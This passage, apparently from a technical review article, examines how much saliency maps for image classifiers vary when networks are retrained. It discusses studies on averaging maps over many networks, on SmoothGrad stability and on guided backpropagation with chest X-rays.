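The two ratios also give a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from the initial weights and how much from the random choices during training. When all the networks share their initial weights, whatever those weights add to every map counts towards the mean rather than the noise. Allowing for this, the initial weights account for only about an eighth of the variance, and the random choices for the rest. The estimate is rough because it treats averages over many images as if they came from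 a single image. But it suggests that most of the noise described as "initialization noise" in the paper's title comes from later in training.

Woerl and colleagues ruled out some simpler causes. A slower and more conventional training procedure gave a ratio of 0.79, still below 1. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function in VGG19 made little difference, and so did changing how the network normalises its activations. The ratio was also unrelated to how well the networks classified an image, so a confident and correct prediction doesn't indicate that its map would stay similar after retraining.

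### Averaging over networks

Woerl and colleagues propose training many networks and averaging their maps of the same image. Averaging n maps multiplies the ratio by √n, which is about 5.5 for 30 networks and 7 for 50. A plain gradient with a ratio of 0.5 would reach about 2.7 with 30 networks, and doubling that would take 120 networks.

Averaging maps across networks requires a complete training run for each network. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, needed up to 12 hours on four graphics cards to train a ResNet-50 on 500,000 ImageNet images. At that rate, 30 networks would take up to 15 days. The averaged map also doesn't describe any single network, so it is of little use for explaining one deployed classifier. Woerl and colleagues point out that it also keeps everything the networks have in common, including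 any effect of their shared architecture.

Ye and Farnia studied an alternative that takes less computation, applying SmoothGrad to a single network. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet images, so their maps differed because of the data as well as chance. Smoothing raised the SSIM between the two plain gradient maps from 0.163 to 0.227. They also measured the overlap between the 500 brightest pixels of each map, dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in either. Smoothing raised this score from 0.061 to 0.122. The number of brightest pixels the maps shared therefore rose from about 57 to about 109, compared with about five for two random selections.

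Ye and Farnia prove an upper limit on how much the smoothed map changes when one training image changes, and this limit falls as the added noise gets stronger. But their upper limit on the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient rises in proportion to the noise. They recommend weaker smoothing for finding out why a network made a mistake and stronger smoothing for studying the data.

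Their result also shows that maps can be stable but useless when there is too much noise. Their proof uses a version of SmoothGrad that limits the size of the noisy images. As the noise grows without bound, the image affects the smoothed score less and less, and the map shrinks towards zero everywhere, so two networks' maps end up agreeing only because both are nearly blank.

### A repeatable map with nothing learned in it

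*How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) defends agreement between networks as a reason to trust explanations. It proposes removing an image from the training set, training again, and comparing the old and new networks' explanations of that image. If the explanations are similar on average over many images, they can be trusted. For example, explanations of "panda" should all point to the black areas around the eyes. But, as before, an edge detector would pass this test perfectly.

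The ratio can hide differences between pixels, as a constructed example with three pixels shows. The first pixel lies on a sharp edge, and the method highlights it because of the image alone. The second lies on a feature that every network has learned to use. The third gets a positive value in half the networks and an equal negative value in the other half, by chance. In the mean map, the first two pixels keep their values and the third is zero. Only the third has a nonzero standard deviation.

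| Method | Fixed by the image | Learned | Chance | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 3 | ±6 | 0.50 |
| B | 12 | 3 | ±6 | 2.06 |
| C | 12 | 0 | ±6 | 2.00 |

Method B has the same learned part and noise as method A, but its ratio is four times higher because its map also shows the edge. Removing everything learned, as in method C, lowers the ratio only from 2.06 to 2.00. Averaging over more networks would not help, because the mean map of method C approaches (12, 0, 0), a clean picture of the edge.

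Guided backpropagation could have a high ratio for this reason, but Woerl and colleagues did not measure the ratio for guided backpropagation, deconvolution or RectGrad. They write only that suppressing negative contributions "appears to already decouple results from training", and cite the 2018 randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. Those tests compared trained networks with random ones, so they do not show how much the guided maps of two trained networks differ. "Decouple" is also too strong, because later experiments found that guided maps depend on the trained convolutional layers.

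The same ratio is roughly 1.5 for an untrained convolutional network with 256 random filters, as estimated from the averaging argument behind image recovery. This is more than twice the plain gradient's best score in trained networks. The plain gradient of the same random network averages to zero, so its ratio would be close to the 0.18 expected from chance. The estimate applies to a network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights, and deeper networks may behave differently.

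Ye and Farnia call their notion of stability "orthogonal" to the randomisation tests. They change the training data but keep the relation between images and labels fixed, so a stable method may pass or fail those tests. A sensible control would be to compute the ratio for a set of untrained networks too. If they scored just as high, a high ratio for trained networks would mean little. Comparing the mean maps of the two sets would show roughly what training had added.

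### Guided backpropagation on chest X-rays

The most direct evidence on guided backpropagation comes from radiology. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020; journal version 2021) tested eight saliency methods on two sets of chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. The first set has 10,675 images, with outlines around any pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The second has 14,863 images, with boxes around signs of pneumonia.

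Arun and colleagues tested whether each method located the abnormality, whether its map changed when they randomised the weights, and whether its maps were similar between two networks of the same design and between networks of different designs. They used two Inception v3 networks and one DenseNet-121 for each dataset.

| Test | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locating the abnormality (average mask in brackets) | 0.707 (0.730) | 0.622 (0.886) |
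| SSIM with the map of a fully random network (threshold in brackets) | 0.355 (0.359) | 0.234 (0.299) |
| SSIM between two Inception v3 networks | below 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| SSIM between Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |

The first row gives the probability that a random pixel inside the marked area is brighter than one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The average mask is the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, so it does not depend on the X-ray being explained. It did better than the guided map on both datasets. By the study's main measure, which gives less weight to the large healthy area, guided backpropagation was statistically indistinguishable from the average mask for pneumothorax and worse for pneumonia.

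They also measured how well guided maps from random networks located disease. The trained network's maps were better for pneumothorax. For pneumonia, there was no significant difference (p = 0.6), even though the trained network classified the disease accurately.

Arun and colleagues acknowledge that a network may use evidence outside the marked area, such as a chest tube, which suggests a pneumothorax. They recommend training a network to mark the abnormality directly if the user wants to know its location. The networks they trained to do this located abnormalities much better than guided backpropagation did.

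Guided backpropagation passed the weight-randomisation test only narrowly. Arun and colleagues set the threshold at the average SSIM between 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. A method passes if randomising all the weights makes its map less similar to the original than this. For pneumothorax, guided backpropagation's SSIM was 0.004 below the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.076 between maps. The plain gradient had a lower SSIM on the same images, 0.250, but failed because its threshold was 0.239. Differences this small are weak evidence that one method depends on the weights and the other does not.

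The guided map stayed above the threshold on both datasets until the randomisation reached the bottom layer. This agrees with the earlier finding that guided maps depend much more on the first layers than on those near the output.

Guided backpropagation scored above 0.5 on repeatability for pneumonia and below 0.5 for pneumothorax. Arun and colleagues chose 0.5 as the threshold because it is halfway between no similarity and identity, and nothing suggests that a map becomes trustworthy there. For pneumonia, at least, the guided maps of two trained networks were clearly more alike (above 0.5) than those of a trained and a random network (0.234). The image and the architecture alone can't explain that difference, so the trained weights must account for some of the agreement.

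However, those weights came from ImageNet as well as X-rays. Both Inception v3 networks started with weights trained on ImageNet and a new final layer. Arun and colleagues describe the networks as randomly initialised, but this can apply only to the new layer. The convolutional layers, which determine most of a guided map, started with the same weights in both networks, so some of the agreement may be left over from ImageNet. There was also only one pair of networks per dataset, so we cannot tell how much the similarity would vary between pairs. Starting each network from independently trained ImageNet weights would give a fairer test.

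On both datasets, agreement between the guided maps of two different architectures, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, was below 0.5 and lower than agreement between the maps of the two Inception networks. A clinician who switched to another classifier of similar accuracy would therefore often see a rather different guided map.

XRAI, which divides the image into regions and ranks them using Integrated Gradients, was the most repeatable of the eight methods. For pneumothorax, its maps from the two trained networks had an SSIM of 0.643. Maps from a trained network and a fully random one were even more similar, with an SSIM of 0.814. As in the constructed example, this would happen if the image contributed most of the map, and the boundaries of XRAI's regions do come from the image. But SmoothGrad, which does not divide the image into regions, showed the same pattern, with an SSIM of 0.176 between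 trained networks and 0.565 between trained and random ones. Some of the effect may therefore come from SSIM itself.

### Other comparisons of retrained networks

Another medical study, described in the survey *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), compared the average maps of identically trained networks on brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease. The distance between runs was about ten times smaller for guided backpropagation, gradient times input and LRP than for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in the output. LRP performed best overall. The survey attributes occlusion's larger distance to the larger area its maps cover, so the distances are a poor guide to which method is more repeatable. Averaging the maps can also hide differences between the explanations of individual scans.

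*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) applied Arun and colleagues' four criteria to X-rays of arms and hands. It measured the overlap of the highlighted areas and compared it with the overlap between radiologists' markings, which averaged 0.613 and is a more meaningful standard than an SSIM of 0.5. The overlap ranged from 0.427 for SmoothGrad to 0.551 for Integrated Gradients between retrained networks, and from 0.250 for SmoothGrad to 0.502 for XRAI between architectures. Five methods, including the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, passed the weight-randomisation test, but none met all four criteria.

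More recent work confirms that retraining can change a map a great deal, but the amount varies between studies. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared networks of nearly equal accuracy using the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP. It included only pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. Changing the initial weights often led to markedly different maps, which agreed less than when other sources of randomness were varied. This fits poorly with the estimate above that initialisation accounts for only an eighth of the variance, so its share probably depends on the network and the training procedure. On image datasets, including less accurate networks hardly changed the agreement, so choosing only the most accurate ones is unlikely to solve the problem.

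*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found much higher agreement. It used ten networks of each architecture, trained to predict how authentic people judge images to be. LIME maps from networks of the same architecture had an average correlation of about 0.85, which is a ratio of about 2.4 by the formula given earlier. In the experiments of Woerl and colleagues, LIME never scored above 1.0. Grad-CAM maps were also highly consistent in the 2026 study.

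How well the maps agree also depends on the measure. In Ye and Farnia's comparison of networks trained on separate images, Grad-CAM maps had an SSIM of 0.872, but their 500 brightest pixels overlapped by only 0.110. ResNet-50's last convolutional grid has 7 by 7 cells, each covering about 1,000 pixels of the image, so the 500 brightest pixels can all lie in one cell. A small shift in the peak then replaces most of them, while the whole map looks the same.

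Comparing regions instead of pixels can make conclusions more stable without averaging dozens of networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) presents a method for finding parts of an image that a network wrongly relies on, such as a mark that happens to accompany a diagnosis. The method uses correlations between the region scores of different networks. The paper reports that individual maps vary with the random seed, but that most of these correlations remained highly stable when ResNet-50 and Inception v3 were retrained with several seeds.
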